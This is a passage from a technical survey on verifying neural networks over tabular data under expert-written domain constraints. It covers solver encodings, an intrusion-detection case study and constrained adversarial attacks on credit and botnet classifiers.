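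A mistake in an encoding is easy to miss. One of Kothari and colleagues' rules is that people without a job work zero hours a week, while people with a job may work any number, including zero. The correct inequality is hours ≤ 168 × employed, since a week has 168 hours. Their table swaps the two features, giving employed ≤ 168 × hours, which allows an unemployed person to work 40 hours and excludes an employed person who works none. A solver accepts either version, so it is worth testing each encoded rule on a few rows known to be valid or invalid.

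### Rules in scaled units

Experts write rules in accounts and dollars, but a model trained on standardised columns reads neither. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, published in 2025, calls this separation the "embedding gap". Suppose open accounts average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and total accounts average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. If a′ and t′ are the scaled values, then a = 4 + 2a′ and t = 10 + 5t′, so a ≤ t becomes

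2a′ − 5t′ ≤ 6.

An applicant with 5 open accounts out of 6 has a′ = 0.5 and t′ = −0.8, so the left side of the constraint is 5 and the row passes. If the applicant instead had 7 open accounts out of 6, the left side would be 7 and the row would fail.

Whole numbers are more awkward because a′ moves in steps of one half. The simplest solution is to keep a as a whole-number variable, write the rules in terms of a, and add the equation a′ = (a − 4)/2 to the query. *Vehicle* (2024), a language for specifying neural networks, is built around this idea. The user states conditions in ordinary units and supplies a "normalise" function that connects them to the network's inputs. The version in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) has "and", "not", "if … then" and "for all", so users can write "for all x, if x is valid, then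 the score of x is positive".

The scaling can also go into the network's first layer. A neuron that multiplies a′ by w and adds c gives the same result as one that multiplies a by w/2 and adds c − 2w. This removes the extra equation, but the weights for columns measured in dollars then differ greatly in size from the weights for columns that count accounts. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that encoding the scaling can slow a MILP solver and make its arithmetic less stable.

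### Tighter bounds on the neurons

Constraints can also make a query easier to solve, because they tighten the limits that verifiers such as Fairify calculate for each neuron's weighted sum. For example, a neuron might have the loan score's housing weights of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.2. With ranges alone, housing's contribution to the sum can be anywhere from −1.3 to 0. Adding the one-hot rule means exactly one weight counts, which narrows the contribution to between −0.6 and −0.2.

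The one-hot rule can narrow the range enough to determine whether the neuron is on or off. Suppose the neuron adds 0.8 to the housing term and then applies ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero. With ranges alone, the sum runs from −0.5 to 0.8, so the solver has to consider both negative and positive sums. With the one-hot rule, the sum runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the neuron is always on and the solver can treat it as plain addition.

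For a neuron that could be on or off, Tjeng and colleagues use a 0/1 variable z. If the weighted sum v lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then the output y = ReLU(v) satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ hz, y ≤ v − l(1 − z).

These force y = v when z is 1 and y = 0 when z is 0. The bounds l and h serve as M, so tighter bounds help here too.

The rules therefore need to be in the bound calculation as well as the final query. Tjeng and colleagues measured a similar effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. They normally calculate bounds only for images close to the one they are checking. When they calculated bounds for all possible images and added the restriction afterwards, the average time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, and the average number of search steps rose from about 2 to 650. The restriction was a small box around an image, so these figures can't be used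 to estimate the gain from tabular rules.

Relational constraints need a slower calculation. For the term 0.3t − 0.3a in the loan score, the separate ranges of t and a give −3 to 3, while a ≤ t raises the lower limit to 0. The verifier can apply such rules by minimising and maximising each neuron's sum subject to all the linear rules, as Mohammadi and colleagues do, but this requires solving two optimisation problems per neuron. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) needs less computation. It uses linear constraints to remove parts of the domain and tighten the bounds of inner layers during the search.

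### When 0/1 variables take fractions

MILP solvers start with an easier problem, called the relaxation, in which 0/1 variables can take any value from 0 to 1. For a single weighted sum, the interval from −0.6 to −0.2 remains correct under the relaxation, because any mixture of categories gives a weighted average of their values. For example, an applicant who is half tenant and half mortgage holder contributes −0.55, which lies between the −0.6 of a tenant and the −0.5 of a mortgage holder.

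Once ReLUs are involved, a mixture can behave unlike any of its parts. Take two housing columns with r + m = 1 and the network

f = ReLU(r − m) + ReLU(m − r).

For a tenant, (1, 0), the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For a mortgage holder, (0, 1), the values are reversed. The output is 1 at both valid rows, so the property "f is at least 0.5" holds. At (0.5, 0.5), however, both terms are 0, and so is the output. A verifier that enforces r + m = 1 but lets the columns take fractions returns this point as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because every applicant is either a tenant or a mortgage holder, so r and m can only be 0 or 1.

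Branching removes the false alarm by splitting the query into one with r = 0 and one with r = 1. The rule r + m = 1 then fixes m, and the output is 1 in both queries, which proves the property. Rounding the fractional point to a nearby valid row would not be enough, because that row passes, but in a larger network some other valid row might fail.

A verifier that can't branch on its inputs is still useful for proofs, since a proof that allows fractions also covers every valid row.

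### The tightest encoding of a single neuron

The solver branches less when the relaxation is closer to the real problem. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the tightest possible relaxation for one ReLU neuron whose inputs are one-hot groups. It describes the inputs as a product of simplices, one for each group. A simplex is the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so it contains the valid patterns of one group and all mixtures of them.

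With the same housing weights, a neuron that adds 0.4 has a sum v of −0.2 for a tenant, −0.1 for a mortgage holder and 0.2 for an outright owner, so the correct outputs are 0, 0 and 0.2. The usual encoding, with l = −0.2 and h = 0.2, gives y ≤ 0.2z and y ≤ v + 0.2(1 − z). For the mortgage holder, the relaxation allows z = 0.25, which makes both limits 0.05. The output can then be as high as 0.05, even though the row is valid and its true output is 0.

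The feasible points of the relaxed problem form a shape with flat sides, and the best value of any linear objective occurs at one of its corners. Anderson and colleagues call an encoding ideal if every corner has z equal to 0 or 1. In that case, optimising over this one neuron never requires branching on z. The usual encoding is not ideal, because the point with z = 0.25 is a corner.

They make the encoding ideal by adding inequalities. Sort the weights in each group from smallest to largest and pick one category, J, from each group. Every such choice gives a valid inequality:

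y ≤ bz + the sum over groups of [w_J z + Σ (w_j − w_J) x_j], where Σ runs over the categories j after J.

Here b is the constant that the neuron adds, w_j is the weight of category j and x_j is its column. Ten groups of five categories give 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, choices for a single neuron, which is too many to write out.

The solver therefore starts with a few inequalities, solves the relaxation and looks for another inequality that the solution violates. It doesn't have to test them all, because each group contributes a separate part of the right-hand side and the solver can find the smallest contribution from each group independently. Within a group, it starts at the category with the largest weight and adds up the x values until the total reaches z. The category where this happens is J. If y is above the resulting right-hand side, the solver adds that inequality and solves again.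 Otherwise, the solution satisfies every inequality in the family. Once the weights are sorted, the work is proportional to the number of columns.

For the mortgage holder, the program starts with outright ownership, where x is 0, and then moves to the mortgage column, where x is 1. The total now exceeds 0.25, so J is the mortgage category. The new inequality is y ≤ 0.3o − 0.1z, where o is the outright-ownership column. Since o is 0 and y cannot be negative, both z and y must be 0, which is the correct output.

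This solves the problem for one neuron, but not for a network. Anderson and colleagues note that a network assembled from ideal encodings need not be ideal. An ideal encoding also allows fractional values in the input columns. In the two-term network above, (0.5, 0.5) still gives an output of 0 under ideal encodings of both neurons, because both neurons output 0 at that point. The user still has to declare r and m as 0/1 variables and let the solver branch on them. A rule that links groups, such as one that ties housing to the type of loan, breaks the product structure. The inequalities remain correct, but the encoding may no longer be the tightest.

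A neuron that reads a single group has an even simpler encoding. The neuron can output only one known value per category, so y = Σ max(0, w_j + b) x_j is correct at every valid row. In the two-term network, this encoding replaces ReLU(r − m) with r and ReLU(m − r) with m. Their sum is always 1, so the false alarm disappears without branching.

Anderson and colleagues tested only the version for boxes, on images of handwritten digits, so it is unknown how much the general method would help on tables. On a network with standard training, the extra inequalities cut the average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds. The usual encoding failed to finish 79 of 100 queries within half an hour.

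### Ratios and products

Some columns come from multiplying or dividing others. A debt-to-income ratio is debt payments divided by income, so payments = ratio × income. The instalment formula multiplies the loan amount by a factor that depends on the interest rate and the term. MILP cannot express a product of two variables directly. Some SMT solvers accept multiplication, but it usually makes them much slower.

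One option is to replace the equation with linear limits that every consistent row satisfies. Suppose income runs from 20 to 100 (in thousands of dollars) and the ratio from 0 to 1. Since ratio × (income − 20) cannot be negative, payments are at least 20 × ratio. The other three combinations of limits work in the same way, which gives

- payments ≥ 20 × ratio
- payments ≥ income + 100 × ratio − 100
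- payments ≤ 100 × ratio
- payments ≤ income + 20 × ratio − 20.

Optimisation textbooks call these limits a McCormick envelope. For an income of 60 and a ratio of 0.5, the true payments are 30, but the limits allow anything from 10 to 50. The limits don't exclude any real applicant, so a proof still holds, but a counterexample may have a ratio that doesn't match its income and payments. Splitting the income range at its midpoint reduces the largest error from 20 to 10 but adds another branch.

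Another option is to approximate a curve with straight pieces. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encodes the curves inside a network this way. Each piece has a 0/1 variable, and these variables sum to 1, so exactly one piece applies. For a 36-month loan of $10,000, the monthly instalment is $304.22 at 0.5% interest a month and $361.52 at 1.5%. A straight line between them gives $332.87 at 1%, which is $0.73 more than the correct figure of $332.14.

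If the query requires the instalment to lie exactly on the line, an error of 73 cents is enough to exclude every real loan at 1%, so a proof would not cover them. The approximation has to be a band. Here, a band that allows instalments up to 75 cents below the line includes all the real loans.

The loan amount is also a variable, so the constraint still contains the product of amount and factor. Linear constraints can express this product exactly if the lender charges only a fixed list of rates. Each rate k gets a 0/1 variable z_k and its own amount L_k, which must be 0 unless z_k is 1. The amounts add up to the loan, and the instalment is Σ g_k L_k, where g_k is the known factor for rate k, so every term is a constant times a variable. The only tolerance needed is half a cent, because lenders round instalments.

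A third option is to verify the preprocessing together with the model. The solver chooses only the amount, rate and term, and the query computes the instalment with the same formula as the lender's software, so no row can have the wrong instalment. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a general way to do this. A small hand-built network in front of the model turns points from an ordinary box into exactly the inputs that the specification allows, and an existing verifier checks the two networks as one.

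One of their constructions adapts easily to the account rule. Let p and q be any two numbers from 0 to 10, and set a = min(p, q) and t = max(p, q). Every choice of p and q gives a ≤ t, and every pair in that range with a ≤ t comes from some choice of p and q. ReLUs can compute both functions, since max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, so the verifier needs no new features.

This method can't produce one-hot groups or whole numbers from a continuous box. ReLU networks are continuous, so as the input moves smoothly from a point that gives (1, 0) to one that gives (0, 1), the output must pass through fractions. The user still needs 0/1 variables or a separate query for each category. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much computation the larger network adds.

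The third option is still the best of the three for columns that software computes from other columns. The verifier may have to use loose limits for multiplication and division inside the formula, which can make a proof harder to reach. But any counterexample is a set of raw inputs, and running the real software on them gives a consistent row. The formula has to match the software in special cases too, such as the value it records when income is zero. Linear limits work better when two columns come from separate records and no formula computes one from the other.

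### Why "or" conditions multiply the cases

Linear solvers are fast when all the conditions must hold together, because each inequality cuts a piece off the domain and leaves a convex region. An "or" can split the domain into separate pieces, and the solver may have to search each one. Tjeng and colleagues note that MILP can handle any domain made of a finite number of flat-sided pieces. However, the number of pieces can double with each independent two-way rule, as the number of cases does with each undecided neuron.

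Many conditions contain an implicit "or". A one-hot group of five columns is a choice between five patterns. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". In a fairness check, "the two people differ in race, sex or age" means at least one of the three differs. Each value can be higher or lower for the second person than for the first, so there are six cases.

Albarghouthi's (2021) textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* covers the standard SMT procedure, DPLL modulo theories. The solver picks a truth value for each condition and uses an arithmetic program to check whether the choices are compatible. If they conflict, it records the conflict so as not to repeat it, and tries again. The procedure needs the formula as a list of "or" clauses that must all hold, and a naive conversion to this form can make the formula exponentially longer. Suppose a lender permits 20 pairs of loan type and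 purpose. Multiplying out "(type 1 and purpose 1) or (type 2 and purpose 2) or …" gives 2²⁰ clauses, more than a million. Tseitin's transformation, which the textbook also covers, gives each pair its own true/false variable and needs only 61 clauses, though the solver still has to search the cases.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025), which checks individual fairness as Fairify does, shows how long solving can take. The researchers set every weight on age to zero in five credit networks, so the weights alone showed that the networks were fair with respect to age. Their tool, PyFair, explores the on/off cases one by one, and it proved only two of the five fair within 30 minutes. One proof took 40 seconds and the other almost the full half hour.

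Mohammadi and colleagues compared SMT and MILP solvers for finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision, with one-hot and ordering rules enforced, on census, criminal justice and credit data. The SMT versions soon reached their limit as the networks grew, while the MILP versions continued to work, although rounding errors sometimes made them miss an answer. The SMT search became much faster after they removed the "or" between a neuron's on and off states wherever the bounds had already settled which one applied.

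Rules can therefore both add cases for the solver to check and remove them. Suppose a neuron adds 0.45 to the housing term. Over the one-hot group, its sum ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, so it could be on or off. Once the solver fixes the housing status, the sum is a single number and the neuron's state is known. The same is true of every first-layer neuron whose only input is housing status. Branching on the categories first often makes sense, because one three-way choice about the applicant can replace dozens of two-way choices about neurons.

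For tree ensembles, the extra rules seem to add little solving time. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) reports finding, within seconds, the smallest change that reverses a decision, for ensembles of hundreds of trees and tables with more than fifty features. Adding constraints that kept the answer plausible did not slow the solver significantly. Those constraints came from a model that scores how unusual a row is, so the result is only indirect evidence about rules written by experts.

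## An intrusion-detection model verified under written constraints

An intrusion-detection model labels each record of network traffic as benign or malicious. Flood and colleagues trained such models, mostly to recognise denial-of-service attacks, which overload a web server with requests. They then used a verifier to prove how the models label traffic that fits written expert rules. They also wanted the models to work on unfamiliar networks, because intrusion detectors often score almost perfectly on one dataset and badly on another with similar attacks.

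### The table and the network

Each row describes a flow, the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. For each of the first ten packets, the row gives the size, the direction, the time since the previous packet and the flags (markers such as SYN, which opens a connection, and ACK, which acknowledges a packet). The row also gives two features of the whole flow, the transport protocol (TCP or UDP) and TimeElapsed, the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. That makes 42 features, all scaled from 0 to 1. If a flow has fewer than ten packets, zeros fill the empty columns.

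This choice of features keeps the constraints simple. Intrusion datasets usually include summary columns such as the mean packet size and its standard deviation, which depend on each other and on the packets. Flood and colleagues left these out because these relations are hard to express for a verifier that accepts only linear constraints.

Even the limits of 0 and 1 on feature values matter. Flood and colleagues ran one of their verified models through BARS, a method that estimates how far a row can move before the decision changes. BARS mostly moved features below 0, where there is no traffic, and reported safe distances well above 1, the width of the whole range.

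The network has two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 neurons, and about 44,000 parameters. Flood and colleagues wrote the specifications in Vehicle and checked them with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for neural networks. The Vehicle compiler splits a specification into separate Marabou queries and, as *Vehicle* explains, converts any counterexample back into the original units. The original units help a person judge whether a flow could exist, because a 30-byte packet is easier to recognise as impossible than a scaled value of 0.02.

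### What the specifications require

The denial-of-service specifications combine four main rules about a normal web connection:

- **Handshake:** the client sends a 52-byte SYN packet, the server replies with a 52-byte SYN and ACK, and the client sends a 40-byte ACK, all over TCP.
- **Web request:** the fourth packet carries the client's request and has a size within set limits, and the fifth is the server's 40-byte acknowledgement.
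- **Timings:** every gap between packets is between 0.000001 and 0.05 (presumably seconds), or the gaps add up to at most 0.2.
- **Sizes:** every packet has at least 40 bytes, and packets five to ten have more than 400 bytes in total.

The 40-byte minimum is a true domain constraint for TCP, because the headers alone take up that much. The other rules describe typical traffic. For example, TCP allows optional fields in the opening (SYN) packet, so 60 bytes is as valid a size for it as 52. A real flow with only seven packets also fails the size rule, because its last three sizes are recorded as zero. A proof limited to flows that pass all four rules therefore doesn't cover some valid inputs.

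Flood and colleagues combine the rules into properties that each specify how the model must classify certain flows. If a flow satisfies all four rules and the client has waited long enough since its last connection, the model must classify it as benign. If a flow has a proper handshake but abnormal timings, the model must classify it as malicious, since some attacks tie up a server by responding slowly. They leave the model to learn how to classify other flows from data.

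Another property covers flows that pass all four rules but follow the previous connection too quickly, as in a flood of requests. The printed equation labels these flows benign, and *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis (Flood, 2025), repeats it. This is almost certainly a misprint for "malicious", because the property describes an attack, and TimeElapsed would make no difference if the verdict were the same as for infrequent requests. The printed equation for abnormal timings also omits a limit on TimeElapsed that the accompanying text describes, so these specifications are worth checking against the published code before reuse.

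### Requiring a verdict on malformed traffic

The property for benign traffic doesn't cover flows that break the handshake rule. Another property requires the model to classify a flow as malicious if it breaks either the handshake rule or the web-request rule.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* supports leaving such inputs out, arguing that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs a network should never meet in normal operation. This is reasonable for a flow with a negative duration, which nobody can send. But an attacker can send a broken handshake on purpose, so it is a valid input even though it violates the protocol. If the specification excludes broken handshakes, a model that classifies them all as benign can still pass verification.

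Requiring a verdict is risky if the rule is too broad. As printed, the property requires the model to classify every flow as "malicious" unless it is a TCP web connection of the expected form. A model proven to satisfy the property will therefore raise false alarms if it receives ordinary UDP traffic or remote logins. The property also covers rows that no traffic could produce, such as one with a packet direction halfway between "in" and "out", so the model has to learn a verdict for those too.

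Checking the property takes fairly little computation. The handshake and web-request rules contain 16 separate conditions, and a flow breaks the rules if any one value is too low or too high, so at most 32 boxes cover every way a flow can break them.

An ordinary program in front of the model can reject malformed flows, just as it can reject out-of-range values, so the proof about the network only has to cover the remaining flows. The later version of Vehicle described in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* exports specifications to four theorem provers. In principle, a developer could use one of them to combine a proof about the filter with the proof about the network.

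### Tightening a specification after each counterexample

Flood and colleagues found that specifications that pass at the first attempt often do so because their conditions are trivial. They usually had to revise their specifications several times. For example, someone who describes benign traffic may forget to limit a flow's duration. The verifier returns a flow with a negative duration that the model classifies as malicious. A person recognises that no such flow can exist, adds the limit and runs the verifier again. Impossible packet sizes, gaps or flag combinations lead to similar corrections.

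Some specifications needed more than 40 rounds of counterexamples and revisions. Each counterexample took about 30 seconds to find, so 40 rounds take about 20 minutes of computing, plus the time a person spends examining the flows.

If the flow is possible, the model is wrong and needs more training. Flood and colleagues also searched for realistic counterexamples and found that delaying packets was the most effective way to evade the model they tested.

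Tightening the specification can hide a real error, because it removes a counterexample whether or not the flow is possible. A new rule can also exclude many flows besides the one that prompted it. Suppose the verifier returns a web flow in which packets five to ten have 40 bytes each, 240 in total, so they contain only headers. An expert decides that a web server must send some content and requires a total above 400 bytes. This rule excludes every flow with 160 bytes of content or less in those packets, but a server can send a reply that short. If the model misclassifies short replies, the verifier will no longer report those errors.

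The main safeguard in this procedure is the expert's judgement, and Flood and colleagues describe no independent review of the rejected flows. One of their results suggests that narrowing the limits cannot make every model verifiable. Their simplest specification covered scans by nmap, a tool that probes computers for open ports. Before they gave the model extra training, they could not verify any of the specified properties, even with narrower limits.

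A stronger safeguard is to test each revision on inputs already known to be valid or invalid. *Spec-Harness* (2026) does this for specifications of ordinary programs, measuring the share of valid inputs that a specification admits and the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. An overly strict condition scores badly on the first measure, and one that admits everything scores badly on the second. Before accepting the 400-byte rule, the expert could run it on recorded web traffic to see whether it rejects any real flows. The recordings should include flows that the expert did not use when writing the rules.

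The expert also needs a standard for calling a flow impossible. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list rules for four intrusion datasets, including the two public ones that Flood and colleagues use. For example, durations cannot be negative, a maximum cannot be below the mean, and flags that exist only in TCP must be zero in other traffic. In the paper, obeying these rules is the weakest of three checks. A stronger check is whether the data support the combination of values, and the strongest is whether someone could reconstruct real traffic from the row.

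In the refinement loop, a broken protocol rule is a good reason to exclude a counterexample. Having few or no similar examples in the data is a much weaker reason, because a new attack can be unusual but valid.

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) automates the loop, using counterexamples to improve detection rules generated from web requests. The rules detected 81.5% of 281 real attacks and raised no false alarms on 281 benign communications. The counterexamples contributed most to detection. The test used attacks that had already been observed, so it doesn't measure how well the rules detect new variants.

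### How much traffic the proofs cover

Flood and colleagues checked their specifications by counting how many recorded flows satisfied the conditions. The table shows the results for denial-of-service (DoS) attacks and for attempts to guess passwords on SSH, a remote login service.

| Flows that the specifications cover | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| DoS attacks, all attack specifications | 99.92% | 100% |
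| DoS attacks, verified specifications only | 65.61% | 82.83% |
| Benign flows, DoS specifications | 7.11% | 2.22% |
| SSH attacks, all attack specifications | 100% | 100% |
| SSH attacks, verified specifications only | 40.94% | 57.44% |
| Benign flows, SSH specifications | 10.88% | 0.12% |

The written attack specifications cover nearly every recorded attack, but the verified specifications cover only 41% to 83%. Coverage of benign traffic is far lower, at 123 of 102,624 flows in the SSH test data. The proofs therefore offer very little assurance against false alarms, though Flood and colleagues call this coverage encouraging because the specifications target only some kinds of benign traffic.

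Part of the missing coverage is deliberate, because every "or" in the constraints can multiply the solver's work. If each of ten packets can travel in either direction, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check. Flood and colleagues kept four common patterns, reducing the number of checks to 16. These patterns cover about 60% of the malicious training data. The proof does not cover an attacker who can produce a different pattern, even if that pattern was rare in the past.

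High coverage can also be misleading. The specification "every flow is malicious" covers all attacks, and a model that labels every flow malicious satisfies it. A better check would also count the benign flows that fall inside the verified attack specifications, because each one is a guaranteed false alarm. Flood and colleagues don't report this count.

Repetitive data also make coverage look better, because one pattern can account for thousands of flows. Flood's thesis found that common intrusion datasets are highly repetitive. A simple model based on packet sizes scored a perfect 1.0 on one type of attack in the 2017 training dataset, but only 0.681 on a mix of real internet traffic and more varied attacks.

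Larger networks take longer to verify. Flood and colleagues trained seven larger models and checked the property for benign web traffic on these and the original, and all eight passed. Verification took 41 seconds for the original network, 239 seconds for one with about 449,000 parameters, and 19,708 seconds (about five and a half hours) for the largest, which has 2.8 million. The largest network has 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 481 times as long.

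Refining the specification on a small model first therefore makes sense. Forty rounds on the largest model would take about nine days if each took as long as the final proof. Reusing the rules is reasonable because whether a flow can exist doesn't depend on the model, but each new model still needs its own proof.

### Why training on the specifications helped

Flood and colleagues added artificial flows to the training data to make the models satisfy the properties. They generated these flows with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an input to increase the model's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The specifications defined that region and the correct label.

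The researchers trained the denial-of-service model on a public dataset from 2017 and tested it on a similar one from 2018, and on attacks they generated with different connection speeds and page sizes. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Trained with specification-based examples, the model scored 0.91 on the 2018 data and 0.95 on the generated attacks, compared with 0.56 on both after ordinary training. The specification-based examples lowered accuracy on familiar data from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96, according to Flood's thesis.

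For comparison, they trained a model for local robustness, so that small changes to a training flow would not alter its classification. The verifier confirmed that the model had this property, but its F1 score on new data was only 0.58. Half the test flows were malicious, so a model that flagged every flow would score 0.67.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, give a formula that covers both kinds of training. For each training row, the program minimises

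λ × (error on the row) + (1 − λ) × (largest violation in region R),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two goals. In local training, R contains everything within a fixed distance of the row. In specification-based training, R can be a box that has nothing to do with any particular row. Their framework allows only fixed limits on each feature, or combinations of such limits. A rule about the total size of several packets can't be written exactly in this form, although a verifier can enforce it.

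Flood and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.58 and the higher scores to the structure of network traffic, which local changes don't reflect. That may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of training also differ in other ways.

One is the size of the changes. Local training let features move by up to 0.1, but the plot of TimeElapsed for training and test flows runs only from 0 to 0.001. A change of 0.1 is a hundred times the width of that plot, enough to turn a typical attack value into a typical benign one. The model had to classify both the same way, so it could hardly use TimeElapsed, which is central to the specifications. A smaller distance for this feature might have given a better result.

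The specifications also supply knowledge about attacks. Unlike a local example, which keeps the label of the flow it came from, a specification can label regions with no training data. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from password-guessing attacks on SSH. For a model trained only on denial-of-service attacks, adding specification-based examples raised the score on these attacks from 0.45 to 0.89 in the 2018 data. Flood and colleagues wrote those examples without using any SSH attacks, but password guessing and denial of service both involve rapid repeated connections, which the examples taught the model to treat as malicious.

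The test conditions may also have favoured the specifications. The generated attacks varied timings and packet sizes, and Flood and colleagues wrote the specifications to help the model handle such variation. This concern applies less to the 2018 data, which they did not generate.

A fairer test of the domain constraints would keep the labels and the size of the changes the same and vary only whether the artificial flows must obey the traffic rules. The scores show that the expert specifications improved the model, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the improvement came from excluding impossible flows.

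## Searching for violations that obey the constraints

Adversarial attacks search for failures without having to prove that none exist, so they can test models that are too large for a verifier. If an attack finds a valid row that the model gets wrong, that row is as good a counterexample as one from a verifier.

Attacks also need to satisfy the domain constraints. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two neural networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the method Flood and colleagues used to generate training flows. They did not enforce any relations between columns. PGD made the credit model misclassify 22.2% of 4,000 Lending Club loans and the botnet detector misclassify all 389 botnet examples. However, every altered row broke at least one constraint, so none counted as a successful attack.

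### A grammar for the rules

The user writes the rules in a small formal language, and the attack software does the rest. Simonetto and colleagues define the language with two lines, in which a vertical bar separates the alternatives:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Here ω is a rule. It can join two rules with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), compare two numbers, or limit a feature f to a list of values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any comparison, including = and ≠. The numbers ψ can be constants, current feature values, results of basic arithmetic (⊕), or xᵢ, the value that feature i had in the original row.

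The symbol xᵢ lets a rule limit how a feature changes. An immutable feature has the rule f = xᵢ. In the botnet data, an attacker can add connections but not remove them, so each connection count has the rule f ≥ xᵢ.

The grammar has no "if", so the user rewrites conditional rules with "or". In the phishing data, the rule that a web address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes (http = 0) ∨ (slash > 0). The grammar also has no powers, but the user can write them as repeated multiplication in the Lending Club instalment formula because loans run for either 36 or 60 months. The user writes the formula once for each term and joins the two versions with "or".

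Given a row x with correct label y and a set of rules Ω, the attack looks for a change δ that meets three conditions:

- the model's prediction for x + δ is not y;
- the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most ε;
- x + δ satisfies every rule in Ω.

Size usually means the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit ε keeps the altered row close to the original, so a human reviewer is less likely to notice anything odd. The attacker in this set-up knows the rules and the model's parameters, and can edit every mutable feature directly.

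### Turning a rule into a penalty

PGD follows the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A rule is either true or false, so it has no gradient. Simonetto and colleagues therefore convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows the further the row is from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ t | max(0, a − t) |
| a < t | max(0, a − t + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
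| p = q | the absolute difference between p and q |
| f ∈ {36, 60} | the distance from f to the nearer of the two values |
| A and B | penalty for A plus penalty for B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

If open accounts a cannot exceed total accounts t, the penalty for breaking the rule is max(0, a − t). An applicant with 5 open accounts out of 6 has a penalty of 0, and one with 8 out of 6 has a penalty of 2. Closing one account or adding one to the total lowers that penalty by 1, so gradient steps that reduce the penalty move both columns towards valid values. If the same row also has a loan term of 40 months, which must be 36 or 60, the distance to the nearest allowed term adds 4, for a total penalty of 6.

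Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, subtracts these penalties from the quantity that PGD maximises:

L(x) = model's error on x − sum of the penalties.

Each step then has the form

xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + ηₖ∇L(xₖ))),

where ∇L is the gradient, ηₖ is the step size, P is a projection and R is a repair.

### Projection and repair

The projection P keeps the row within distance ε of the original. If the total change is (0.6, 0.8), its length is 1, so with ε = 0.5, P halves the change to (0.3, 0.4).

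Shrinking a change in this way is harmless if all the rules are linear inequalities, because every point on the line between two valid rows is then valid too. Equations with products don't have this property. Suppose debt payments must equal income times the debt-to-income ratio. An applicant with an income of 20 and a ratio of 0.5 has payments of 10, and one with an income of 60 and a ratio of 1 has payments of 60. Halfway between them, income is 40, the ratio is 0.75 and payments are 35, but they should be 30.

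The repair step R recomputes such columns. For every rule of the form "feature = formula", it checks whether the two sides match and, if not, overwrites the feature with the formula's result. For example, when an attack lowers a loan amount, the repair recalculates the monthly instalment. With a penalty alone, the instalment might still be a few cents off, which would violate the equation.

Simonetto and colleagues note that their 2024 version of the repair preserves ranges, types and immutable features, but may break other relations. For example, raising a loan amount also raises the instalment, which could then exceed a cap based on income. The repaired row can also lie slightly outside the distance limit until the next projection. The published procedure goes through the equations once, so the order of the rules matters if one recomputed column feeds into another.

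Some dependent features have no known formula. For these, *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) trains regression models to predict the dependent features from the features that influence them, and uses the predictions to update the row during an attack. This works only if the dependencies aren't circular. The predictions are estimates, so the method suits loose relationships better than exact equations.

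An apparently simpler method is to run an ordinary attack and then have a solver move the result to a nearby valid row. Simonetto and colleagues tried this with PGD and a commercial solver, and it never succeeded. For the botnet data, the solver found a valid row every time, but the network classified all of them correctly. For the loans, it found a valid row within the distance limit in only 2.4% of cases, and the model classified all of those correctly too. The solver uses only the rules, so it can easily undo the changes that caused the error. *CaFA* (2025) returns to this approach with rules learned from data and a projection designed to preserve the wrong prediction.

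### How a penalty traps the search

CPGD did only slightly better than PGD. It produced a valid row for 61.7% of the loans and a misclassified row for 22.0%, but a row that was both valid and misclassified for only 9.9%. It failed on all the botnet examples.

The search can end on an invalid row. Suppose an applicant has 5 open accounts out of 6, the total is immutable, and each extra open account raises the model's error by 1.5. Going from 5 to 6 raises L by 1.5. Beyond 6, each account adds 1.5 to the error and 1 to the penalty, so L still rises by 0.5. The search continues to the top of the range, 10 open accounts out of 6, where L has risen by 3.5. That row is impossible, but no nearby row scores better. If the row with 6 open accounts already fooled the model, the search has passed over a valid row that worked.

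Doubling the penalty fixes this example, because L then falls by 0.5 for each account beyond 6. But heavy penalties can keep a search from moving from one valid row to another. For the loan term, the penalty rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at 48, then falls back to 0 at 60. A search that starts at 36 months and takes small steps may therefore never reach 60 months, even if that change would fool the model.

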